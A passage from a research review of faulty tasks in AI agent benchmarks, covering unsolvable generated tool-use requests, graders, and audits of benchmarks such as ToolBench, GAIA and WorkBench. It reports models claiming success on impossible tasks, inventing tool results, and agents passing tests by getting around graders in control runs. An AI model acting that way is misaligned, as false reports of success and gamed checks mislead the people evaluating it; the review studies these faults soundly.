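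To exclude useless exercises, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, tried to solve each one, and a program ran the solution against the tests. The same model judged whether the exercise suited the theme and concept and gave enough information. Fifty plain requests produced about 8 distinct exercises that passed these checks, as measured by the Vendi score. The divergent-then-convergent prompt produced about 12, compared with about 13 without the checks, so filtering for quality reduced variety only slightly in this case. Thinking step by step did no better than the plain prompt, so the gain probably came from collecting ideas before applying the constraints rather than from extra reasoning alone.

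Three people who had taught programming then sorted exercises into groups of similar ones without knowing which prompt had produced them. They did not see exercises from the plain prompt, because its automatic scores had been so close to those of the step-by-step prompt. Among 50 exercises, they found about 9 groups for the step-by-step prompt and about 16 for the divergent-then-convergent prompt. The automatic scores were about 8 and 12.

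The experts and the Vendi score therefore agreed on which prompt gives more variety, but the experts found more variety than the score did, especially in the more varied set. One likely reason is that exercises on the same theme and concept have similar embeddings even when a teacher would call them different, which lowers the score. The experts' counts are also rough, because each expert sorted exercises on a different theme, all on the concept of variables, so there is no way to tell whether two experts would have formed the same groups.

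## Why are some generated tasks unsolvable, and how many are?

Some generated tasks are unsolvable mainly because generators usually write a request without trying to carry it out, so a missing function or name goes undetected. In two separate counts, roughly three in ten tasks in the test set of ToolBench, which ChatGPT generated in 2023, were unsolvable. Newer generators seem to produce fewer unsolvable tasks, but few researchers have measured how many.

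### How a task becomes impossible

Sometimes none of the supplied tools can do what the user asks. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to create a temporary email address and then read its latest message. The two available functions list email domains and fetch a message by its ID, so neither can create the address.

Other requests lack a detail that the tools need. One user in the same paper asks about the films of "a famous actor", and another wants an invoice sent to "my client". An agent that can ask the user for the missing detail may still succeed if the user has it. If the benchmark allows only one message, the agent has to guess, and the grader may compare its guess with a detail the generator made up. In one of Iskander and colleagues' examples, the user asks about the weather in "a specific location", and the reference solution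 looks up San Francisco. Instructions can also contradict themselves. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts conflicting constraints in its most serious class of faults, those that make a task unsolvable. It classes gaps that a knowledgeable person could fill as less serious.

In benchmarks with a simulated database, the data can make a task unsolvable. A request to cancel an order is impossible if the order does not exist, or if it has shipped and the shop's rules forbid late cancellations. To prevent this, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates customer-service tasks, instructs the model that fills the database to check that every ID in the expected actions exists and that every record starts in a state that allows the action. A reviewing model then looks for defects that would stop a competent agent from completing the task.

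Inaccurate documentation can mislead both the generator and the agent. Suppose a calendar function is documented as searching all events but returns only those in the next seven days. A generator that relies on the description may write a request about a meeting next month, which no agent can find. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) sorted faults in tool descriptions into 18 kinds, labelled the descriptions of more than 10,000 Model Context Protocol servers, and found the faults to be pervasive.

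Even when tools are documented accurately, a pipeline can connect them in ways that make no sense. Many pipelines link two tools if an output of one has the same name as an input of the other. *ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that opens a support ticket and returns a "ticket_id", and another that cancels a cinema ticket and needs a "ticket_id". A program that matches names will link them, and the model then has to write a request that uses the support ticket's ID to cancel a cinema ticket.

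A task can stop working when a service it depends on closes, changes its format or starts to require a paid account. Months after ToolBench's release, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (*StableToolBench*, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to its functions, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the others failed because the function was unavailable, and some because the benchmark's access key did not cover it. Mistakes in ToolBench's processing of the documentation, rather than changes to the services, caused some of the failures. Guo and colleagues later fixed these mistakes.

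Finally, the reference solution or the grader may be wrong, so that a correct attempt fails even though the task is technically solvable. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tasks from ScienceAgentBench. The first tells the agent to analyse one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads another. The second asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters, but the grader searches the list for drug names. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed it in several rounds, so this fault is not limited to generated tasks.

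But generators readily produce it. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' generated dialogues, the user asks to pay $201.40, but the recorded call charges 20140. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), which turns questions from a programming forum into command-line tasks, lists typical faults in tests written by models. Such tests may assume a particular file path, contain inconsistent values or check for properties that do not follow from the task.

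*GroundAct* (2025), which generates household tasks for simulated agents, reports why tasks failed its review. Of the rejected tasks, 37.2% were ambiguous or lacked information, 31.6% had an unreachable goal or an unmet precondition, and 22.4% required something that the objects' physical properties ruled out. The remaining 8.8% had other problems. The proportions would differ for tasks in an office or a shop, where few requests depend on objects' physical properties.

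### The request comes before the attempt

Trying the task would reveal most of these faults, but usually nobody does so before the request is written. *TOUCAN* is typical. It gives a model a server's description and a list of its tools, and has it analyse the tools, pick one or more and write a realistic question that needs them. The model writes the question without having called any tools, so it cannot know that a search returns an empty list or that a function rejects the domain "example.com".

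People who wrote requests from documentation alone would make the same mistakes, but an expert normally goes on to solve the task, which can reveal them. Having a second model read the task is a weaker safeguard, because that model relies on the same documentation as the generator, and wrong documentation can mislead both. Wang and colleagues use a model to rate MCP-Bench tasks and discard any that score below nine out of ten for solvability, but they also inspect the tasks by hand, partly for this reason.

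Solutions that a model writes without running anything have the same weakness. Khandelwal and colleagues checked for invented content in 200 dialogues from each of three pipelines that generate training data for tool use. Such content includes a function that does not exist, an argument that nobody supplied, or a result reported without any call. Only 16.5% of the dialogues that GPT-5-mini generated with ToolFlow's prompts had no invented content, compared with 46.5% for ToolDial, which uses GPT-4o. The figure was 80% for the researchers' own pipeline, ToolWeave, which plans in advance whether each argument comes from the user or from an earlier call.

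Not all of that invented content would make a task unsolvable, and Khandelwal and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals. But the ToolFlow result suggests that using a newer model does not fix the problem if the procedure stays the same.

Some builders leave out the reference solution because they consider it the harder part to produce. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) generates command-line tasks with tests but no solutions, because producing correct ones is "prohibitively difficult without human verification". This avoids wrong reference solutions, but it also removes the easiest proof that a task can be done. An unsolved task could then be either hard or impossible, and builders can't tell which until an agent solves it or a person works out why none can.

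### Tasks that are impossible on purpose

Some benchmarks deliberately include impossible requests to test whether a model reports that it cannot do what the user wants. *ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 700 hand-annotated test items, covering toolsets that lack a necessary tool or whose tools are too limited. Models have to classify tasks as solvable or unsolvable, plan a solution and identify what is missing. The two leading models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored 45.3 and 37.0 out of 100, and most of their errors came from misjudging solvability.

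When a task is deliberately impossible, the grader rewards a model that stops and explains why. The reference solution of an accidentally impossible task usually describes a success that can't happen, so a model that correctly stops will fail, while one that invents a plausible result might pass.

Tasks can also be made unsolvable on purpose, as a test. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), GPT-4o wrote requests for each of 296 tools that could be answered only with that tool. The researchers then withheld the tool or replaced it with an irrelevant one. One request is for the current time in a particular village, with no clock function available.

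Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, start from solvable tasks instead. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including API-Bank and τ-bench, and kept the successful runs. If every successful run of a task used a certain function, they treated that function as essential and removed it. This gave 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. The rest were still solvable, perhaps by a route that none of the three models had taken.

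Cheng and colleagues told each model to judge whether a task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it was not. GPT-5.5 still continued in 23.5% of the impossible cases, and Qwen3.5-9B, the worst of the nine models, did so in 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent lowered the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. A few models gave correct answers without the essential function, which Cheng and colleagues took as a sign that these models had learned the benchmarks during training.

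These results suggest that a model may report finishing a task that is impossible, so anyone who uses a model to screen generated tasks also needs to check the outcome independently.

### Six criteria for ToolBench and ToolAlpaca

Iskander and colleagues made the most detailed study of faults in generated tool-use data. They examined the training sets of ToolBench, with about 125,000 examples, and ToolAlpaca, with 4,200, both generated by ChatGPT in 2023. ToolBench requests may need up to five calls, while ToolAlpaca requests need one or two and use tools with cleaner documentation that a model rewrote.

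They defined three criteria for the request and three for the reference sequence of calls, and annotated 50 examples from each set by hand. They then had a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 apply the same criteria to both full sets. For solvability, they asked it whether the supplied functions could provide everything the request needed. When they asked directly about missing details, the model found only 36% of the faulty requests. It found 84% when they had it extract each required value from the request and mark the ones it could not find.

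| Criterion | An example fails if | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | the request lacks a needed detail | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence | its parts do not belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability | the tools cannot do what it asks | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameter alignment | a call has a missing, wrong or invented value | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency | the calls do not cover the whole request | 33.6% | 13.6% |
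| Minimality | some calls are unnecessary | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| Any of the six | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

An example can be faulty and still solvable. A request for a list of basketball players and a random joke is incoherent, but an agent can fulfil it. An unnecessary call does no harm if grading depends only on the final result. However, Iskander and colleagues count missing details under specificity rather than solvability, so a benchmark that doesn't let the agent ask questions would have more impossible tasks than the solvability row shows.

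The checker also makes mistakes. On the 50 hand-annotated ToolBench examples, it had a precision of 0.70 for solvability, meaning that 70% of the requests it flagged were really unsolvable. Its recall was 0.78, meaning that it flagged 78% of the unsolvable ones. The corrected share for the full training set is

18.2% × 0.70 / 0.78 ≈ 16%.

This correction is based on very few cases. The published figures imply that the checker flagged ten of the 50 requests, seven of them correctly, and missed two. The annotators therefore found nine unsolvable requests to the checker's ten, so the formula multiplies the checker's total by nine tenths. If the annotators had found one more that the checker missed, the estimate would return to 18%. A rough allowance for sampling error gives a range of 9% to 24%.

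For ToolAlpaca, the same calculation raises the estimated share of unsolvable requests from 12.7% to about 19%, because the checker caught only three of the six in the sample. That would make ToolAlpaca's share slightly higher than ToolBench's, but six cases are far too few to tell which is worse.

The human labels are uncertain as well. The annotators, who were the researchers themselves, labelled the same 20 ToolBench examples before dividing up the work. Their agreement on solvability, meaning whether the documented tools were enough to fulfil the request, had a kappa of 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

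The correction is more reliable for the overall error rates, because many more of the annotated examples had at least one fault and the checker caught at least 90% of those in each set. The corrected rates are about 79% of examples for ToolBench and 37% for ToolAlpaca. In many of the faulty ToolBench examples, the request was fine but the calls were wrong.

About 16% of the requests in ToolBench's training set were unsolvable, and the share was higher in its test set. Five annotators read 674 of the 1,100 test requests and judged 32.7% unsolvable, 27.6% lacking in detail and 21.5% incoherent. One likely reason for the difference is that Qin and colleagues kept a training request only if ChatGPT had found a solution path for it, whereas the test requests had no reference solutions. The unsolvable requests left in the training set suggest that ChatGPT sometimes reported success on requests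 that the tools could not fulfil.

### Training on the cleaner examples

Iskander and colleagues next tested whether the faults affect a model trained on the data. They first cleaned the ToolBench test set, rewriting requests where they could and discarding 37.7% of them, which left 420. They then trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023, on different selections of the training data and had ChatGPT judge how many test requests each version fulfilled.

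The model passed 35% of the tests when trained on 10,000 randomly chosen examples, 49% when trained on 10,000 that met the three criteria for requests, and 52% when trained on 10,000 that met all six. It passed 45% when trained on the original 73,000 examples, so training on about a seventh as many worked better once the checker had removed most of the faulty ones.

They also scored each training example without using a list of faults, by giving it to the untrained model as the only example in its prompt and measuring how well the model handled seven requests written by hand. Training on the 10,000 highest-scoring examples gave a pass rate of 43%, compared with 24% for the 10,000 lowest-scoring. Adding this measure to the six criteria raised the pass rate from 52% to 54%, which is within the margin of error.

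The gains on ToolAlpaca were small. A random 2,000 examples gave 48%, 2,000 clean examples gave 54%, and the full set of 4,200 gave 56%. With only 100 test requests, these differences could be due to chance.

Faulty examples evidently hurt training on ToolBench, but the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from unsolvable requests, because no selection removed only those. Filtering the requests produced 14 of the 17 points of improvement over the random selection, but the requests' faults also include missing details and unrelated parts.

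### Which ToolBench test tasks are solvable?

Guo and colleagues tried to create a fixed list of the solvable tasks in the ToolBench test set, so that everyone would score models on the same tasks. They used GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 to assess whether each of the 1,100 tasks was solvable. They kept a task if "more than two models" classified it as solvable, which taken literally means all three. This left 765 tasks, or 70% of the set.

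The other 30% is close to the 33% that Iskander and colleagues' annotators found by hand in part of the same set. This agreement suggests that the total is roughly right, but it is weaker evidence that individual tasks were judged correctly. When people checked 100 of the verdicts on solvability, GPT-4 Turbo was right in 80% of cases, Gemini Pro in 82% and Claude 2 in 71%.

Requests that combine several tools are more often unsolvable. The judges accepted 474 of the 600 single-tool tasks (79%) but only 291 of the 500 multi-tool tasks (58%). If a request had two independent parts, each with a 79% chance of being solvable, both would be solvable 62% of the time, which is close to the 58% that the judges accepted.

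### A pass for every impossible task

ToolBench's original scoring gave models points for unsolvable tasks regardless of their answers. As Guo and colleagues describe the rule, GPT-3.5 first judges whether a task is solvable. If it judges the task unsolvable, the attempt passes automatically. If it judges the task solvable, the attempt passes when GPT-3.5 also judges that the answer solves it. When GPT-3.5 is unsure, the result can be random.

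The idea is reasonable, since a model should not lose points for failing an impossible task. But the score then depends heavily on GPT-3.5's verdicts, and only 65% of those that people checked were correct. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT six times on the same 200 single-tool tasks. In three runs it could not return to an earlier step, and in the other three it used Qin and colleagues' search method, which allows this.

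| Method | Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged to solve the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
| Forwards only | 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Forwards only | 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Search | 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Search | 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Search | 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

The number of tasks counted as unsolvable ranges from 23 to 68 across the rows, though it should be constant because every row uses the same tasks. From the first run of one method to the first run of the other, the pass rate rose from 33.0% to 50.5%, even though the number of answers judged to solve the task fell from 19 to 17. In the first search run, 68 of the 200 tasks (34%) earned a pass whatever ChatGPT did.

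This casts doubt on how much search helps, which Qin and colleagues put at more than 28 points, but not on whether it helps. When Guo and colleagues scored ChatGPT only on the 765 listed tasks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it averaged 63.0% with search and 46.6% without. That gap is only about 16 points, although part of the drop from 28 may come from the change of tasks and judge.

A fixed list does not help if the tools disappear. When Guo and colleagues disabled some of the working tools, scores fell sharply. They therefore put a virtual server in front of the services. It returns a stored response if it has one for exactly the same call, and otherwise tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response that fits the documentation. The server held about 165,000 stored responses by February 2024. With this server, scores hardly changed even when half of the working tools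 were down.

A person who compared 50 of the imitated responses with the documentation found 90% of them reasonable. But the responses are still made up. If an agent asks for tomorrow's weather, it gets a believable temperature, which is enough to test whether it can call the function but not whether its answer is true. The server also can't make a task solvable if the tools could never fulfil the request.

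### Rates for current generators

ToolBench and ToolAlpaca were generated with ChatGPT in 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a generator in 2026. Few newer measurements exist, and it seems that no recent study has had people judge a large sample of tool-use requests before any filtering, as was done for ToolBench's test set. The recent figures cover different kinds of task at different stages of production, and they do not all count the same fault.

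The closest comparison is *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a customer-service benchmark from October 2026. Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) sample a workable sequence of tools, fill in its details from the live database and then turn it into a request. A program replays each reference solution to check that it still works. People also reviewed all 580 test tasks and found that 101, or 17%, needed correction. Their criteria included a concrete goal, enough information, a working reference solution and agreement with the company's policy, so probably only some of the 101 were unsolvable. To check for remaining faults, a person attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed on every try, and completed them.

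Kamiński and colleagues' generator also takes actions before it writes a task. Their annotators judged 99% of the questions valid, but that figure excludes the reference answers, which were less reliable, so it is not directly comparable with Singh and colleagues' figure.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for command-line tasks. OpenAI's o3 attempted each candidate task that had passed automatic checks of its starting environment 16 times, and the researchers discarded the tasks it never completed, about half of them. Half is an upper limit on the unsolvable share, because some of the discarded tasks may have been solvable but too hard for o3. However, o3 succeeded on all 16 attempts at about half of the tasks they kept. If most solvable tasks were that easy for it, a fair number of the discarded ones were probably broken.

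Such figures depend heavily on the strength of the model that attempts the tasks. *X-Coder* (2026) used single attempts to estimate how many of its generated programming problems are flawed. DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed fewer than a fifth of the tests on 13.1% of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9.6%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting on 3.1%. The models attempted the same problems, so most of those that R1-0528 failed this badly were not impossible. Even the 3.1% may include some problems that a stronger model would solve.

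In *RoboWits* (2026), people steered a simulated robot by hand through 60 randomly chosen tasks and completed all of them. With a sample of 60, the true unsolvable share could still be as high as about 5%. The generator's intended solution worked in only 55 of the 60 tasks. As in other sets, the requests were more reliable than the reference solutions. In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026), a robot agent completed about 38% of the generated tasks, and the researchers traced failures on another 12% to task design.

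| Source | Type of task | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Customer service | Tasks that reviewers found in need of correction | 17% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Command line | Candidates that o3 failed 16 times | about 50% |
| *X-Coder* | Programming | Problems on which GPT-5 passed under a fifth of the tests | 3% |
| *RoboWits* | Robot simulation | Tasks that people could not complete | 0 of 60 |
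| *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* | Robot simulation | Tasks that failed because of their design | 12% |

An average of these numbers would mean little. They show that a current generator can produce a set in which nearly every task is solvable, and that reviewers can still have to correct a sizeable share of tasks after automatic checks.

Faults are more common in complicated tasks, as they were in ToolBench. The design faults in the November 2026 robot study were concentrated in tasks with several actions, and GroundAct's reviewers accepted fewer tasks as complexity rose. Builders who make a benchmark harder by discarding the tasks that models solve easily therefore also raise its share of broken tasks.

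## How do experts write and check tasks, and how often are theirs faulty?

Experts usually check a task by solving it before release, or by having someone else solve it. This catches many of the faults that generators leave in, but reviewers still find broken tasks in most of the expert-written benchmarks they examine closely. Estimates of the share of faulty tasks range from almost none in some benchmarks to more than a third in others. Many of the remaining faults are ones that a successful solution doesn't reveal, such as an instruction that omits something the writer knew, or a grader that rejects correct work.

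### Two strangers answer each question

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general-purpose assistants that can browse the web and read files. The questions are tedious rather than difficult. One example is how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients in early 2018, according to a US government website. The answer is 90. Few questions require expert knowledge, so GAIA is a better example of careful checking than of tasks written by specialists.

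The researchers wrote the first questions and gave them, with instructions, to paid annotators, who wrote more. For most questions, the writer chose one or more sources that were likely to last, such as a Wikipedia article or an attached document, and combined facts from them into a short answer that does not appear anywhere in plain text. The writer then recorded the answer, the steps and tools used, and the time taken. Two other annotators answered the question independently. The question passed if all three answers agreed; otherwise, the researchers corrected or dropped it.

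Only 68% of the questions were good as they stood. The rest needed correction or removal, even though each writer had already answered the question. A typical fault is failing to specify which version of a web page to use. The writer has one version open and doesn't notice that another gives a different answer. Mialon and colleagues remark that such ambiguities are "rarely obvious to the creator".

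That 32% is close to the share of unsolvable requests in ToolBench's test set, but the two figures measure different faults. Most of the disagreements in GAIA needed only a simple fix, and the fixes came before release.

When two people independently reach the same number as the writer, the answer is very likely right, because wrong answers seldom coincide. The check is weaker against an ambiguity that all three people resolve in the same way, and Mialon and colleagues accept that some of these remain. They also argue that question writing is hard to automate without losing variety and interest, but they made that judgement in 2023 and did not test it against a generator.

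### The builder completes the task

Comparing answers works when the answer is a number or a name, but it is harder when a task involves editing files and messaging colleagues, because two people can both do good work and end up with different results. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built 175 tasks of this kind, set in a simulated software company with its own code repository, file storage, project tracker and chat system. Language models play the other employees.

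Xu and colleagues began with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists occupations and the tasks each involves. They estimated the total value of each occupation's work by multiplying the number of people in it by their median salary. General managers, nurses, software developers and financial managers were among the occupations with both many workers and high pay. The researchers excluded jobs with a lot of physical labour, such as nursing, and chose a software company as the setting because it employs people in many of the remaining occupations.

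The researchers took ideas for individual tasks from O\*NET's lists, their own work experience, and lists they brainstormed with language models. A model may therefore have suggested some of the tasks, although people selected and built all of them. For each task, the builder wrote the instruction, divided the work into checkpoints with point values, added the necessary files and records, and wrote a program to grade each checkpoint. Most of these programs make simple checks, such as whether the agent has downloaded a code repository and started its server. Where the result is harder to define, a language model grades it against written criteria.

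An agent's score on a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns six of ten points therefore scores 0.3, and only a complete solution scores 1. Mistakes in a single checkpoint can matter a great deal under this rule, because an agent that fails one faulty checkpoint loses the whole second half of the score.

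The builders had to provide screenshots showing that a successful attempt gets full marks. The lead researchers reviewed the code for every task, and after all the tasks were finished, people checked the data, graders and points again. About 20 computer science students, software engineers and project managers took part. Xu and colleagues did not have the resources to let professionals attempt the finished tasks, so the evidence that each task can be done comes from people who knew what its grader checked.

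### A function computes the outcome

Styles and colleagues wrote WorkBench's 69 task templates by hand. Of these, 48 involve only one of the five databases and 21 involve several. For each template, they also wrote a function that computes the correct final state of the databases, so they did not have to record a separate answer for every task. A program then filled in the blanks in the templates, using three different phrasings, and ran the functions to get the reference solutions.

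In one of the harder templates, the agent should book a 30-minute meeting with Sam at the earliest free time tomorrow if website page views fell by more than 10% in the past week, and otherwise send Sam a reassuring email. The function counts the page views, works out which action is correct and, if necessary, finds the free slot. Computing the answers this way avoids the errors people would make working out 690 of them by hand. But a mistake in the function affects every task that depends on it, and a function that reads the databases directly can compute an answer that an agent cannot reach through its tools.

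Both problems occurred. Two of WorkBench's creators returned to it two years later, and Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, list the faults they corrected:

- Some tasks asked the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest or most tasks. The search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff, so an agent could not count everyone's tasks.
- One instruction always read "more than", but the function sometimes computed the answer for "less than". An agent that followed the instruction failed.
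- In all ten tasks that asked for an email with a given text, the instruction showed line breaks as a backslash and the letter n, while the reference solution had real line breaks. An agent that copied the text exactly failed.
- A function that looked for the person with the fewest overdue tasks ignored everyone who had none.
- One task asked the agent to postpone a meeting until it ended at 18:30, although the same instruction ruled out meetings that end after six. An agent that refused was right but failed.

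Styles and Miller changed the instruction or the reference solution in 56 of the 690 tasks (8%). The corrections affect about 14% of tasks when changes to customer records and grading are included. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one, so the faults had lowered its score by eight points.

The best agent they tested, Claude Fable 5, now completes 97.7% of the corrected tasks, so at most 16 tasks can still be impossible to pass. No reviewer could have set so low a limit in 2024, when the best agent completed 43%. The pass rate is weaker evidence that the reference solutions are right, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024. A model could have learned a wrong reference solution in training and passed by repeating it.

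### What a solution leaves unproved

When a person completes a task before release, this shows that the task could be solved at that time and that the grader accepted at least one correct solution. The grader may still reject other correct solutions or accept incorrect ones, and the task may stop working later. All three problems have occurred in well-known benchmarks.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks for web and desktop agents had marked as failures. Two language models judged each attempt from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then independently reviewed every attempt on which the models disagreed and a sample of the others. In 16 cases (10.7%), the grader had rejected a correctly completed task. For example, WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, marked an agent as failing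 even though it had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. In another seven cases (4.7%), the task itself was broken.

About 15% of these failures were not the agents' fault, with a margin of error from 10% to 22%. The overall share of faulty tasks in the benchmarks could be higher or lower, because the sample contains only failed attempts. The share also varied with the grading method. None of the 24 failures from WorkArena, whose graders check specific records in a business application, turned out to be wrongly marked.

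Some graders have the opposite fault and pass attempts that should fail. τ-bench's grader passed an agent that sent only empty replies on 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that only 6% of the retail tasks are intentionally impossible, so the same grading rule had far less effect there. They also found that in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent can pass by copying out the whole database.

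An expert who solved all of these tasks properly would not have noticed either problem, because correct refusals and correct answers both pass, as they should. Running an agent that does nothing reveals the first problem and takes little effort, but the builders have to think of it. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven.

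Tasks can also break after release. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. This lowered the score of a leading open-source agent on those tasks by 28 points. Dong and colleagues found five broken tasks among AssistantBench's 23 failures, all with similar causes, such as a search engine that no longer responded or a page that required visitors to prove they were human. These tasks may have been sound when their writers solved them.

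### An audit of 168 benchmarks

The largest search for such faults, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (May 2026), covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The researchers took the benchmarks from the release reports of five leading models and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 first collected each task's instruction, environment, tests and reference solution in a common format. A second agent read these files without running the task and looked for faults in the instruction, the environment or the grading. To rate a problem, it had to imagine giving only the instruction to five experienced developers. If most could reliably produce a passing solution, the problem did not count as a fault, however hard the task was. If they could pass only by looking things up or guessing which of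 several reasonable approaches the tests accept, the fault was minor. If no amount of expertise could make up for the missing or misleading information, it was major.

The agent found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. In benchmarks of agents and tool use, 20.6% of tasks had a major fault. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and most common in medicine and safety (about 42% each).

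Some of these reported faults are not real. Reviewers checked 56 findings of major faults, from 12 prominent benchmarks, and judged 73% correct, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. If those rates applied to every task, the overall share with a major fault would be between 19% and 23%, and the share for agents and tool use between 15% and 19%. This correction is rough because the 73% figure comes from only 56 findings and could be as low as about 60% or as high as about 83%, and because the other 156 benchmarks may contain material that is harder to judge.

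The audit also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes for 22 of its 89 tasks. When the auditing agent could read records of earlier attempts as well as the task files, it found 14 of the 21 separate faults that the researchers identified in the main fixes. When it read only the files, it rated five of the 89 tasks as having a major fault. Missed faults could therefore offset some or all of the false alarms.

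None of these percentages is an error rate for expert-written tasks, because the audit groups benchmarks by subject and does not separate tasks that people wrote from those that a model or a program generated. Some of the collections are also poorly suited to grading. For example, the agent found major faults in 255 of 500 items from *Artificial Hivemind*, whose open-ended requests have no single correct answer.

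Results for individual benchmarks are more useful here, and six well-known sets written by people show how much the rate of faulty tasks varies. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam contain difficult academic questions from specialists, and GDPval consists of assignments from professional work.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault | Share |
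|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 | 6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 137 | 27% |
| TheAgentCompany | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| GDPval | 220 | 80 | 36% |

These figures include false alarms. TheAgentCompany's may be too high because some of its tasks deliberately leave out information that the agent has to get from a simulated colleague, and an auditor that reads only the files could mistake this for a fault. Even so, the rates vary far too widely to support a general claim that expert-written tasks are sound or faulty. The sets with complicated files and results have high rates, which fits the researchers' observation that faults increase with the complexity of the environment and the grading. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, since its rate is high although most of its questions need only a short answer. This may be partly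 because the questions are so specialised that few people other than the writer can check them.

### What the writer takes for granted

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* suggests that experts' tasks contain such faults because the more someone knows about a field, the less likely they are to state their assumptions. The necessary context seems too obvious to mention. Reviewers from the same field don't notice the omission because they already know the context, and reviewers from outside don't know enough to tell what is missing. In one example, the instruction is to "sort the records", but the tests accept only descending order by a second field that the instruction never mentions. In another, the agent has to inspect a project's history with a program that is not installed.

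The explanation is plausible, but the audit does not test it, because it doesn't compare experts' tasks with anyone else's. GAIA's question writers needed no special knowledge, yet almost a third of their questions required correction, which suggests that expertise may not be the main cause. Anyone who writes a question with the answer in front of them can overlook information that a reader lacks. Models omit necessary details too, as they did in about a fifth of ToolBench's training requests.

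Missing context also explains only some of the faults. In mathematics and science, where answers are short and programs can compare them exactly, about two thirds of the faults are in the instructions. In retrieval and safety benchmarks, more than half are in the grading, which often relies on a language model or a long list of criteria, and clearer instructions would not fix those faults.

When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Some models also changed places in the rankings.

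### When every model fails

A benchmark meant to be difficult will contain many tasks that no model passes, and its builders have to find out which of these are broken. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined this problem in the production records of Terminal-Bench 3. Contributors had submitted 1,081 proposals, and the records include scored attempts at 639 tasks. For 125 of these tasks, no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt, meaning one where it wasn't told to cheat.

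The records contain the same two checks that TerminalWorld's builders use, one run with the reference solution and one without any solution. In a third kind of control run, an agent tries to pass by any means available, which shows whether it can get around the grader. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used these runs, together with logs and reviewers' comments, to put each of the 125 tasks into the first category that applied:

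| Finding | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 | 11% |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 | 6% |
| An agent can pass, but only by getting around the grader | 4 | 3% |
| The records do not show whether the task can be solved | 21 | 17% |
| The reference solution passes, with none of the problems above | 78 | 62% |

Of the 125 tasks, 26 (21%) were defective, or 18 (14%) excluding technical breakdowns, which may be the fault of the system that ran the task. If all the unresolved tasks were defective as well, the share would be 38%. In one defective task, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent had done any real work. Another task had a working reference solution, but agents failed it 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. A leaderboard would show a score of zero for both tasks.

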